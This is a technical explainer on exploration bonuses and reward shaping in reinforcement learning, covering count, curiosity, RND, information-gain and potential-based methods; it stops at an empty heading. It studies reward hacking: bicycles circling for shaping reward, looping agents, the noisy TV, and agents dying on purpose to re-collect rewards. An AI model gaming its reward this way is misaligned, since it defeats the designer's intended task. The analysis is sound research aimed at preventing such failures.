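# Intrinsic Reward Design and Its Failure Modes: Designer Assumptions, Sub-optimal Policies and Reward Hacking

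## How an exploration bonus enters the learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. This method has worked for backgammon, Go and Atari games, and developers now use it to train language models. It works badly when reward is rare. If a task gives reward only on completion, an agent that has never completed it has nothing to learn from.

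A common remedy is an exploration bonus, a second reward that the agent gets for exploring, for instance for reaching situations it has rarely met. Exploration bonuses are a type of intrinsic reward, which Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a reward that depends only on what the agent observes in its lifetime, with no access to hidden facts about the environment. The reward that defines the task is the task reward, which most of the literature calls "extrinsic". Bonuses have helped agents make progress on tasks where they would otherwise hardly ever have earned the task reward, but they have also led agents to neglect the task for the bonus.

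### A maze with one reward

Suppose a maze has ten rooms in a row, each with two doors that look alike. One door leads to the next room, while the other drops the agent outside and ends the attempt. In room ten, the correct door is the exit, and going through it gives a reward of 1. Nothing else in the maze gives a reward.

This is a small Markov decision process, the field's standard formal model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines one by five parts: a set of states (here the rooms), a set of actions (the two doors), a transition rule that gives the odds of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those odds depend only on the current state and action, so how the agent reached room six doesn't affect where its doors are likely to lead.

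A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually as probabilities given what it has observed. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with each later reward multiplied by a further power of γ:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight through the maze receives its reward of 1 on the tenth action, so its return from room one is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Under the best policy, V is 1 in room ten and 0.39 in room one, and in room one Q is 0.39 for the correct door and 0 for the other. An agent that knew these numbers could take the door with the higher Q. Many agents have a separate component, the critic, that estimates V or Q from experience.

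At the start the agent knows none of this and picks doors at random. Its chance of reaching the exit in one attempt is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and V in room one under this policy is about 0.0004. Every failed attempt returns zero whichever doors the agent tried, so an agent that learns only from reward knows no more after 900 failures than it did at the start. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyzes nearly the same chain of states and concludes that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the chain's length.

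*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example. In its "deep-sea" grid, a boat must go right N times in a row to reach a chest that may hold treasure or a bomb, and each move right incurs a small penalty. An agent acting at random reaches the chest once in 2^N episodes on average, which for N = 50 is about 10¹⁵ (the paper's "quintillion" is a slip that doesn't affect the argument). The standard method of taking the best-looking action and occasionally a random one does no better, because the penalty makes going right look bad until the agent has seen the treasure. But an agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise has a reason to head for it, and finds the best policy within N episodes.

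### Adding the bonus

An exploration bonus supplies such a reason in the form of reward. At every step the agent receives

R + βF

where R is the task reward, F the bonus and β the bonus coefficient, and it learns to maximise the expected discounted sum of the two together. Papers differ in their letters: *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), for example, has e + β·i, for extrinsic and intrinsic.

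Because the return is a sum, it splits into a task part and a bonus part. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses this split to train a separate value estimate for each part, then adds the two estimates. The policy with the highest total return need not have the highest task return, so maximizing the total can produce a policy that is sub-optimal for the task.

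The oldest and simplest bonus counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is

F = 1/√N(s).

The square root comes from statistics. As Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, explain, the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of observations, so the bonus tracks how much the agent may still be wrong about that state. In the version that Strehl and Littman analysed in 2008, which counts state-action pairs, this gives a guarantee on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. Suppose β = 0.1 and the agent enters room four for the first five times:

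| Visit to room four | F = 1/√N | R + βF, with R = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.045 |

After sixteen random attempts at the maze, the agent will on average have entered room one 16 times, room two 8 times, room three 4 times, room four twice, room five once, and room six probably never. F for its next visit is then 0.24 in room one, 0.33 in room two, 0.45 in room three, 0.58 in room four, 0.71 in room five, and 1 in room six. The task reward was flat across these rooms, but F increases towards the rooms the agent has visited least, and the correct doors lead to those rooms.

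In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents on MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes, for about 20 million frames per run. On the hardest map, the agent had to find a key and open a door in a large grid before it could reach the goal. The agent with a plain count bonus learned to do this in four of ten runs, and the agent without a bonus learned it in none.

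If the coefficient β is too small, the bonus does little to help the agent explore, while too large a value trains the agent to pursue the bonus instead of the task. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues set β by hand for each map and each bonus, trying values from 1 down to 0.000001. For the count bonus they settled on 1 on three maps and 0.01 on the other two, so no single value suited every map, even with one formula and one family of mazes.

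### Other ways to compute the bonus

Counting breaks down when the agent sees images, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues get round this with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which gives each image a probability, and compare the probability ρ before the model has learned from the image with the probability ρ′ just after. The pseudo-count is

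N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the model is a plain tally and a state has appeared in two of ten observations, then ρ = 2/10 and ρ′ = 3/11, and the formula returns 2. For an image that resembles earlier ones, the formula returns a count in proportion to the resemblance. An agent trained with this bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which most earlier agents scored close to zero.

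Prediction error is another measure of novelty: an agent predicts badly what it has rarely seen. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on this idea. An encoder turns each observation s into a short list of numbers, its features e(s). One network, the inverse model, guesses from the features of two successive observations which action the agent took between them, and its errors train the encoder. A second network, the forward model, takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features ê(s′). Up to a scaling constant, the bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

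F = ‖ê(s′) − e(s′)‖².

The inverse model is used to select which features the agent predicts. An agent that predicted raw pixels would keep making errors on leaves moving in the breeze, and would collect a bonus for watching them. The leaves don't help the inverse model infer which action the agent took, so training does not push the encoder to represent them.

Random network distillation (RND), from Burda and colleagues, drops the prediction of the future altogether. It uses a network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the remaining error:

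F = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The output of f has no meaning in itself, but a network predicts it more accurately on inputs like those it has trained on, so a large error marks an unfamiliar observation. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new examples of that digit fell as the digit's share of the training images grew. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although with far more training than the pseudo-count agent had. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that how fast the RND bonus falls with each visit depends on how the network happens to learn, whereas 1/√N falls at a known rate.

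Information gain pays for a change in the agent's beliefs. In VIME, the method of Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, the agent keeps a probability distribution p(θ) over possible models θ of how the environment works, and updates it after each step. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the new beliefs and the old:

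F = D_KL(p_new(θ) ‖ p_old(θ)).

In the maze, an agent that thinks either door of a new room is equally likely to be correct gains exactly 1 bit by opening one of them, and 0 bits on every later visit. A count bonus stays positive long after that. Losing the bonus after one visit is right here, because opening a door once settles where it leads, but in a noisy environment the bonus may vanish too soon. Bellemare and colleagues show that information gain is at most 1/N̂, and they cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. On a fifth visit, 1/N is 0.2, less than half of 1/√N (about 0.45).

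Empowerment measures how much the agent can influence what happens next. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

F = max I(a; s′ | s),

where a is a sequence of actions, s′ the state it leads to, and I their mutual information: the number of bits that the final state reveals about the actions. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. Belikov's example is a grid cell with four open neighbours, where four moves lead to four different places and a single step is worth 2 bits. A room in the ten-room maze is worth 1 bit, and that is so whether the agent has never seen it or has entered it a thousand times. Empowerment draws an agent towards places with many options, which may or may not be new ones.

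Policy entropy, finally, rewards the agent for keeping its choices random:

F = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the sum runs over the actions. A fair coin-flip between the two doors scores 1 bit, and always taking the same door scores 0. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a text of 2026, the same objective appears with a payment of −log π(a | s) for the action taken, which has the same average. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add this term with a weight α, which does the job of β, and recover the ordinary objective as α goes to zero. The term stops the agent from settling too early on one of several promising actions, but it contains no record of where the agent has been. On the smaller key-and-door map of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, an entropy bonus brought success in eight runs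 out of ten, as many as no bonus at all, and on the large map in none.

### Why most bonuses are not ordinary rewards

The reward function of a Markov decision process assigns one number to each step, where a step consists of a state, an action and the next state. The task reward for going from room three to room four is 0 every time. The count bonus for that same step is 1 the first time and 0.447 the fifth, so it cannot be a function of the step alone.

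Most intrinsic rewards change during learning. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, note that in general these rewards depend on everything the agent has done in all its training episodes so far. Count-based methods store that history in a table, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND store it in the weights of their predicting networks, which change as the agent gathers data, and VIME stores it in the agent's beliefs. Policy entropy depends on the current policy, so it also changes during learning. Empowerment is the exception. As Belikov stresses, it is a property of the state, the available actions and the way the environment responds, so it is a true reward on states, although if the agent has to estimate it, the estimate will change.

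The difference matters because the standard proofs that learning converges assume a fixed reward function. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes the counts as a hidden part of the state, which affects the agent's reward but which the agent cannot see. If the designer adds the counts to what the agent observes, then "room four, entered once" and "room four, entered five times" become different states, and the reward function is fixed again. But this makes the learning problem much larger. Ten rooms with counts from 0 to 99 allow 10²⁰ different tables of counts.

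It also means that "the best policy under R + βF" is ambiguous for most bonuses. The policy that would earn the most if the bonus were frozen at some moment of training can differ from the one that earns the most over the whole course of training, with the history treated as part of the state.

### What to ask of a bonus

Each of these formulas measures a proxy for useful exploration, so a policy can score highly without exploring well. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs one simple environment in which particular count, prediction-error, empowerment and information-gain objectives can each be maximised by a policy that gathers less informative experience than another available policy would.

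Anyone who adds an exploration bonus has to examine what it assumes. A count-based bonus needs a rule for when two situations are the same, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module relies on the assumption that anything that neither affects the agent nor responds to it can be ignored. The designer also has to ask which policy maximises R + βF, since that policy may rank low under the task reward alone. A third concern is whether the agent can collect the bonus without doing what the bonus was meant to encourage. For example, an agent rewarded for failing to predict pixels can collect its bonus by watching a television showing static, which is known as the noisy TV problem. Such failures raise the suspicion of reward hacking, in which the agent increases the reward it optimises while doing worse by the reward its designer intended.

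## What early reward shaping showed: circling bicycles and the potential rule

Reward shaping, a term from experimental psychology, means adding any extra reward to the task reward to guide learning. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace it to B. F. Skinner, who trained a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it. Exploration bonuses are one form of reward shaping, but designers also write extra rewards by hand, usually for visible progress towards a goal. The best-known early failures came from these handwritten rewards and led to a theorem about which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

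### The bicycle and the ball

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest, so every lap increased its total reward. The learning algorithm had found a good policy for the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had written.

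In *Shaping*, lecture notes from Brown University, Parr (2024) describes the soccer example, in which a designer rewards a robot player for scoring and adds a reward for getting the ball. The agent "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly, and never tries to score. Parr also gives a variant of the bicycle example in which the extra reward is for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do better by staying upright and riding in circles.

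In both of Parr's examples, the small rewards add up until they outweigh the large one, and Parr thinks it is tricky to size them so that this doesn't happen. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) managed it for a simulated soccer team they bred by genetic programming, a method that recombines the programs with the best scores. They scaled the credit for approaching the ball to about a thousandth of a point and the credit for kicking it to about a hundredth, while a goal earned at least a whole point. Each item on their list of rewards outweighed all the smaller ones combined. Their team finished in the middle of the rankings at the RoboCup-98 competition.

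This worked because the credit for kicking was capped in each game. A reward that the agent can collect at every step can add up to much more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 2, twice the value of a single reward of 1 received immediately. To choose a safe size for the small reward, the designer would need to know how often the agent can collect it and how long the agent needs to reach the large one.

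### A loop in numbers

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions earns −1, the move into the goal earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right between positions. Such a move then earns 2, while a move to the left still earns −1. A trip from the first position to the fourth and back takes three moves each way, so it earns 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 3, and the agent can repeat it without limit.

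Suppose the designer also subtracts 3 from the reward for every move to the left. This is the same as giving the four positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a score of 9, then adding the change in score to the reward at each move. The round trip now earns 3 × 2 − 3 × 4 = −6, the same as under the task reward alone.

| Route from the first position | Task reward only | With 3 added for each move right | With the change in score added |
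|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip, then the goal | 91 | 109 | 100 |
| Ten round trips, then the goal | 37 | 136 | 46 |

Rewarding only moves to the right makes the direct route the worst of the three. If the reward is the change in score instead, every route gains 9 and the original ranking is preserved.

Harutyunyan and colleagues ran a larger version of this problem. Their agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal and a limit of 10,000 steps per episode (one attempt). They added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes, the agent with this bonus got worse at reaching the goal because it learned that it could keep collecting the bonus by moving in a loop. At their discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses on a direct route of about forty moves have a discounted sum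 of about 33, while the bonuses from stepping right and left forever have a discounted sum of about 50.

### Why the potential rule leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of the remedy. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives for each step from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

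Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states, where the agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for going back down.

To see what this does to the return, take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the shaping rewards, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

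The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this telescoping. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state.

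Every path that starts in s gains the same −Φ(s), so the action value with shaping is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in s. If one door was better than the other by 0.2 before shaping, it is still better by 0.2, so the best action in each state remains the best. As Klassen notes, the identity holds for every policy, so a policy that was nearly optimal for the task is still nearly optimal after shaping and falls short by the same amount.

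*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn shaping reward when rewards are discounted, contrary to a common summary of the theorem. Suppose γ = 0.9, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent is at distance 6. If it stands still, it receives 0.9 × (−6) + 6 = 0.6 at every step, and the discounted sum over an unlimited future is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it instead goes to the goal in two steps, by way of a point at distance 3, it receives 3.3 and then 3, and the discounted sum is also 3.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 6. Standing still therefore earns no more shaping reward than any other course of action.

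The cancellation only works if the γ in the shaping reward is the one the agent uses to discount its return. Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave γ out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). What remains after the partial cancellation acts like an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 9 just short of the goal, this would be worth 0.9 for every step the agent stayed there, a small version of the reward that sent the bicycle in circles.

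The theorem allows any bounded potential, but some help much more than others. Klassen points out that the ideal choice is V(s), the value of a state under the best policy. In the ten-room maze, V is 0.39 in room one and rises to 1 in room ten. Suppose Φ = V, with a potential of zero outside the maze. The shaping reward in room one is then 0.9 × 0.43 − 0.39, or zero, for the correct door and −0.39 for the wrong door. The agent learns which door is wrong the first time it tries it, without having to reach the exit first.

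A designer who knew V would not need learning, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues built potentials from distances and subgoals. In one of their test grids, as Klassen describes it, each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that the agent would make 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −22.5 for a square 18 moves away. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag collected.

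### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward F(s, a, s′) cannot be written as a change in potential, then for some transition rule and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this result in full.

For example, suppose actions a and b both lead from state s to the same next state, and F gives a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b. No potential can produce this difference, because the change in potential is the same for both actions. If the task reward is 0.5 higher for b, the agent should choose b, but adding F makes a better by 0.5. The designer of F could not have ruled out such a task without knowing something about the task reward.

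The converse therefore applies to designers who want a guarantee that holds in every environment. Harutyunyan and colleagues state this condition in a footnote, where they say the potential form is necessary "given no knowledge of the MDP dynamics". A designer who knows enough about the dynamics can safely use some other rewards too. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for only the left door of room four is not a change in potential, but it does no harm in the maze, whichever door is correct, because room four is worth 0.53. But if the reward for the exit were only 0.01 and the left door led outside, taking the bonus and ending the attempt would be worth more (0.01) than going on to the exit (about 0.005). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

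The risk of adding a reward without a potential depends on the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw this when they moved from the grid to the cart-pole problem, in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. They rewarded the agent directly for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This reward isn't a change in potential either, but the agent did less badly than the one on the grid, probably because the rewarded pushes are mostly the ones that keep the pole up.

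### An attempt to make any reward safe

A potential that depends only on states is awkward for a designer who wants to recommend an action. In 2003, Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the rule to potentials over state-action pairs in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The amount subtracted from Q now differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions.

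Harutyunyan and colleagues show how easily a potential can penalize the action it was meant to encourage. Suppose an expert wants to encourage action a in state s, so they set Φ(s, a) = 1 and leave the potential at zero everywhere else. Without discounting, an agent that follows this advice receives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1. To avoid this, the expert would have to raise the potential of whatever comes next, which requires knowing how the environment responds.

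Their solution was to let the agent learn the potential. The expert writes down any reward R†, and while the agent learns its task it also learns a second value function Φ, trained on −R†. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward has the form of a change in potential, and on average it equals the expert's reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues derived that the shaped action values differ from the true ones by the initial potential Φ₀. If Φ started at zero, they concluded, there was nothing to add back and the optimal policy was safe. On the 20 × 20 grid, their agent used the advice that had trapped the naive one and learned faster than an agent with no advice.

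This result is suspicious because an agent that receives R + R† on average is receiving a reward that, by the converse theorem, can change the optimal policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The telescoping sum starts when the agent chooses its action, so the amount missing from Q at time t is the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which equals Φ₀ only for the first action the agent ever takes. By the time Φ has captured the expert's reward, it is far from zero and differs between actions.

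A later test of the original scheme used a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who rewarded the agent for moving away from it. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even when it was made to explore more at the start. Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested the scheme only with helpful advice, so their tests could not reveal this flaw.

Behboudian and colleagues restored the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy by adding back the current potential, and the agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even though shaping was meant to speed up learning. The researchers explain that the potential keeps changing during learning. When the expert's rewards are positive, Φ becomes more and more negative, so the agent adds back a lower potential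 than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which counts against the actions the expert recommended.

### The last state of an episode

The telescoping argument lets the path run on forever, so that the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes. Most training consists of episodes that stop, for instance when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the return for an episode of N steps. Shaping changes it by

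γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The second term is again the same whatever the agent does. The first depends on the state in which the episode ends, which the agent's actions partly determine.

In Grześ's example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can choose between two goals. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

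Setting Φ to zero in the state where an episode ends fixes this. The two goals are then worth 0 and 100, as they should be. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, and explains that this fails because the sum then ends one step sooner and still includes the potential of the second-to-last state, which can cause the same problem. If a state ends one episode but occurs in the middle of another, its potential needs to be zero only in the episode it ends.

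A flat reward for every step raises the same problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere gives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step. This does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it gives the agent a reason to put off finishing a task that can end. Setting the final potential to zero removes that reason, because the last step then gives 10, the same discounted total the agent would have received by continuing forever.

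When a time limit cuts an episode short, whether the potential should be set to zero depends on how the learning algorithm values the last state. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, assuming that the algorithm gives the last state a value of zero, as if nothing could follow. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot trained to kick a ball in several directions, requires the potential to be zero "only at a true termination". Many algorithms value the last state using the critic's estimate of what would have followed without the time limit. That estimate already accounts for the potential, so setting Φ to zero as well would introduce an error.

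The robot's designers used a potential-based reward that depended on how close the robot was to losing its balance. Most of their reward weights traded off staying upright against kicking well. They could weight this reward heavily because, in theory, a potential-based reward doesn't change the optimal policy, whatever its weight.

### A potential as a starting belief

Wiewiora's 2003 paper explains how a potential affects an agent while it is learning. It compares two agents that each keep a table of Q estimates and update it by Q-learning. The first agent receives the shaping reward. The second receives no shaping reward but starts with the same initial table as the first, with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

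After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward received and the maximum runs over the actions in s′. For the first agent, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to r. For the second, the estimates for s′ are higher by Φ(s′) and the estimate for s is higher by Φ(s), which changes the error by the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two agents make identical updates throughout learning. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), equally for all actions in s, and the usual rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between actions. So the two agents also behave alike.

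A potential on states is therefore a starting belief about how good each state is. If a designer gives room four of the maze a potential of 0.5, the second agent begins by believing that the wrong door is worth 0.5. Both agents move their estimates halfway towards each new result. The second agent gets nothing each time it tries the door, so its estimate falls to 0.25, then 0.125, and is below 0.001 after ten tries. The first agent starts from zero and receives −0.5 each time, so its estimate falls to −0.25, then −0.375, and approaches −0.5. In both cases, the designer's opinion of room four no longer affects the estimate of what the door leads to.

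This gives another reason why the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. The last state's value is zero by definition, so the agent keeps no estimate of it that a starting belief could change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* derives the requirement this way.

A wrong belief still slows learning. Wiewiora recalls earlier results on tasks in which the agent must find a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, the number of steps in the search may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Optimistic estimates keep the growth polynomial in an environment without randomness. Osband and colleagues' agent had this advantage when it assumed that the chest held treasure. Grześ cites a related condition for R-max, an algorithm that assumes the best about any action it hasn't tried often enough. Shaping preserves this optimism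 if the potential of every state is at least its true value. A designer who is unsure should therefore set potentials too high rather than too low, at least for algorithms that explore by optimism.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and direct shaping rewards for teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly, but the results were less sensitive to how the designer scaled the rewards. The paper also notes that most successful work in robotics has used direct rewards, which don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. For an agent with a small table of states, Wiewiora advises leaving the rewards alone and adding the potential to the initial value estimates.

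The bicycle's reward could not wear off in this way. An agent that receives a reward of 3 for every move to the right will still receive 3 however long it learns. An exploration bonus is also reward that the agent actually receives. Most bonuses depend on the agent's history, so the 1999 theorem does not cover them, but Forbes and colleagues, among others, have extended the potential rule to such bonuses.

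## Where the designer's assumptions enter a bonus

A designer who writes a potential function knows that it encodes assumptions about the task. The assumptions in an exploration bonus are easier to miss, because a formula such as 1/√N doesn't refer to any task. The designer still decides what N counts, which features the agent predicts, when the counts reset to zero, and how heavily to weight the bonus. Each of these decisions suits only some environments.

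### What counts as new

Forbes and colleagues tested a count bonus on DoorKey, a small MiniGrid map where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. They defined a state, for counting, as the agent's position plus whether it held the key. They left out the direction the agent faced and whether the door was locked, unlocked or open, because including them would have multiplied the number of states. The map has at most 36 free squares, so their definition gives at most 72 states. Including the four directions and three door conditions would raise that limit to 864.

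This counter is based on the assumption that everything worth exploring changes either the agent's position or whether it has the key. In DoorKey that is nearly true. Opening the door earns no bonus, but it gives the agent access to unvisited squares. The assumption would be false in a room where the agent stands on one square and has to set three switches on the walls around it. The switches have eight combinations, but the counter treats them all as one state, so the bonus shrinks with every attempt. A counter that distinguishes more states can also fail. If the state included a clock, every state would be new and the bonus would never shrink.

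Bonuses based on prediction error involve the same choice in another form, since the designer decides what the agent predicts. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the agent predicts features that help to infer its own actions. Suppose that in the ten-room maze a painted arrow above each pair of doors points to the correct one. The arrow never moves and the agent can't change it, so it doesn't help the inverse model infer actions, and training does not push the encoder to represent it. The agent may then get no bonus for finding the arrow, even though it is the most useful thing in the room. RND doesn't filter its input in this way, but it relies on the assumption that observations the network treats as similar really are similar. A lamp that changes from red to green alters only a few pixels, so the error may barely rise even if the change means that a door has opened.

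The designer also has to decide how long a state stays familiar. Forbes and colleagues reset their counts at the start of each episode. MiniGrid draws a new map for each episode, so square (3, 4) may hold a key in one and a wall in the next, and a lifetime count would treat the two as the same place. In a maze that never changes, resetting makes little sense. After 10,000 attempts at the ten-room maze, a lifetime count gives a bonus of 1/√10,000 = 0.01 for entering room one, while a count that resets still gives 1. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several earlier comparisons of lifetime and per-episode bonuses, including one that analysed why lifetime bonuses contributed little.

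### Death and the price of novelty

Whether the agent can still expect a bonus after it dies affects how much risk it takes. Suppose an agent earns an average bonus of 0.1 per step, which makes its future bonus worth 10 at γ = 0.99. A difficult jump leads to a secret room worth an extra 5, but half of all attempts end in death. If the bonus stops at death, jumping is worth half of 15, or 7.5, which is less than 10, so the agent stays away. If the bonus carries on at the same rate in the next episode, jumping is worth 12.5, which is more than 10, so the agent tries it.

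Burda and colleagues argued that the bonus return should continue past the end of a game. They estimated the value of each return separately, so they could still end the task return when the game ended. They did this because an agent might otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Letting the bonus continue assumes that an agent that dies loses only the time needed to get back. That assumption holds in a video game but not for a real robot that breaks when it falls down the stairs.

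Some designers make the opposite assumption and give the agent a small constant reward for every step it stays alive, hoping that surviving longer will give it more chances to score. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used this "live bonus" as a baseline in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, and it helped in two of five simulated robot tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. They point out that a robot trained on the live bonus alone would have no reason to move forward. Similarly, if an agent in a maze can stand still, a live bonus rewards it for doing so.

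The coefficient β sets how much novelty is worth relative to task reward. In the DoorKey experiments of Forbes and colleagues, agents trained with β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99 took 37.3 steps per episode after training, against 35.9 for agents with no bonus. In the test with β = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, agents without a bonus never learned the task. Agents with the bonus learned it but took 60.5 steps, compared with about 36 for the best of the corrected bonuses. As with handwritten rewards, the right weight depends on facts about the task that a designer rarely knows in advance.

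A designer can avoid fixing the bonus's weight permanently by letting the bonus fade. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy, and recommends bonuses that fall to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics. This assumes that the dynamics don't change after the agent has learned them. If a locked passage opens late in training, an agent whose bonus has already faded has no incentive to go back and look.

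### What a bonus assumes the agent gets wrong

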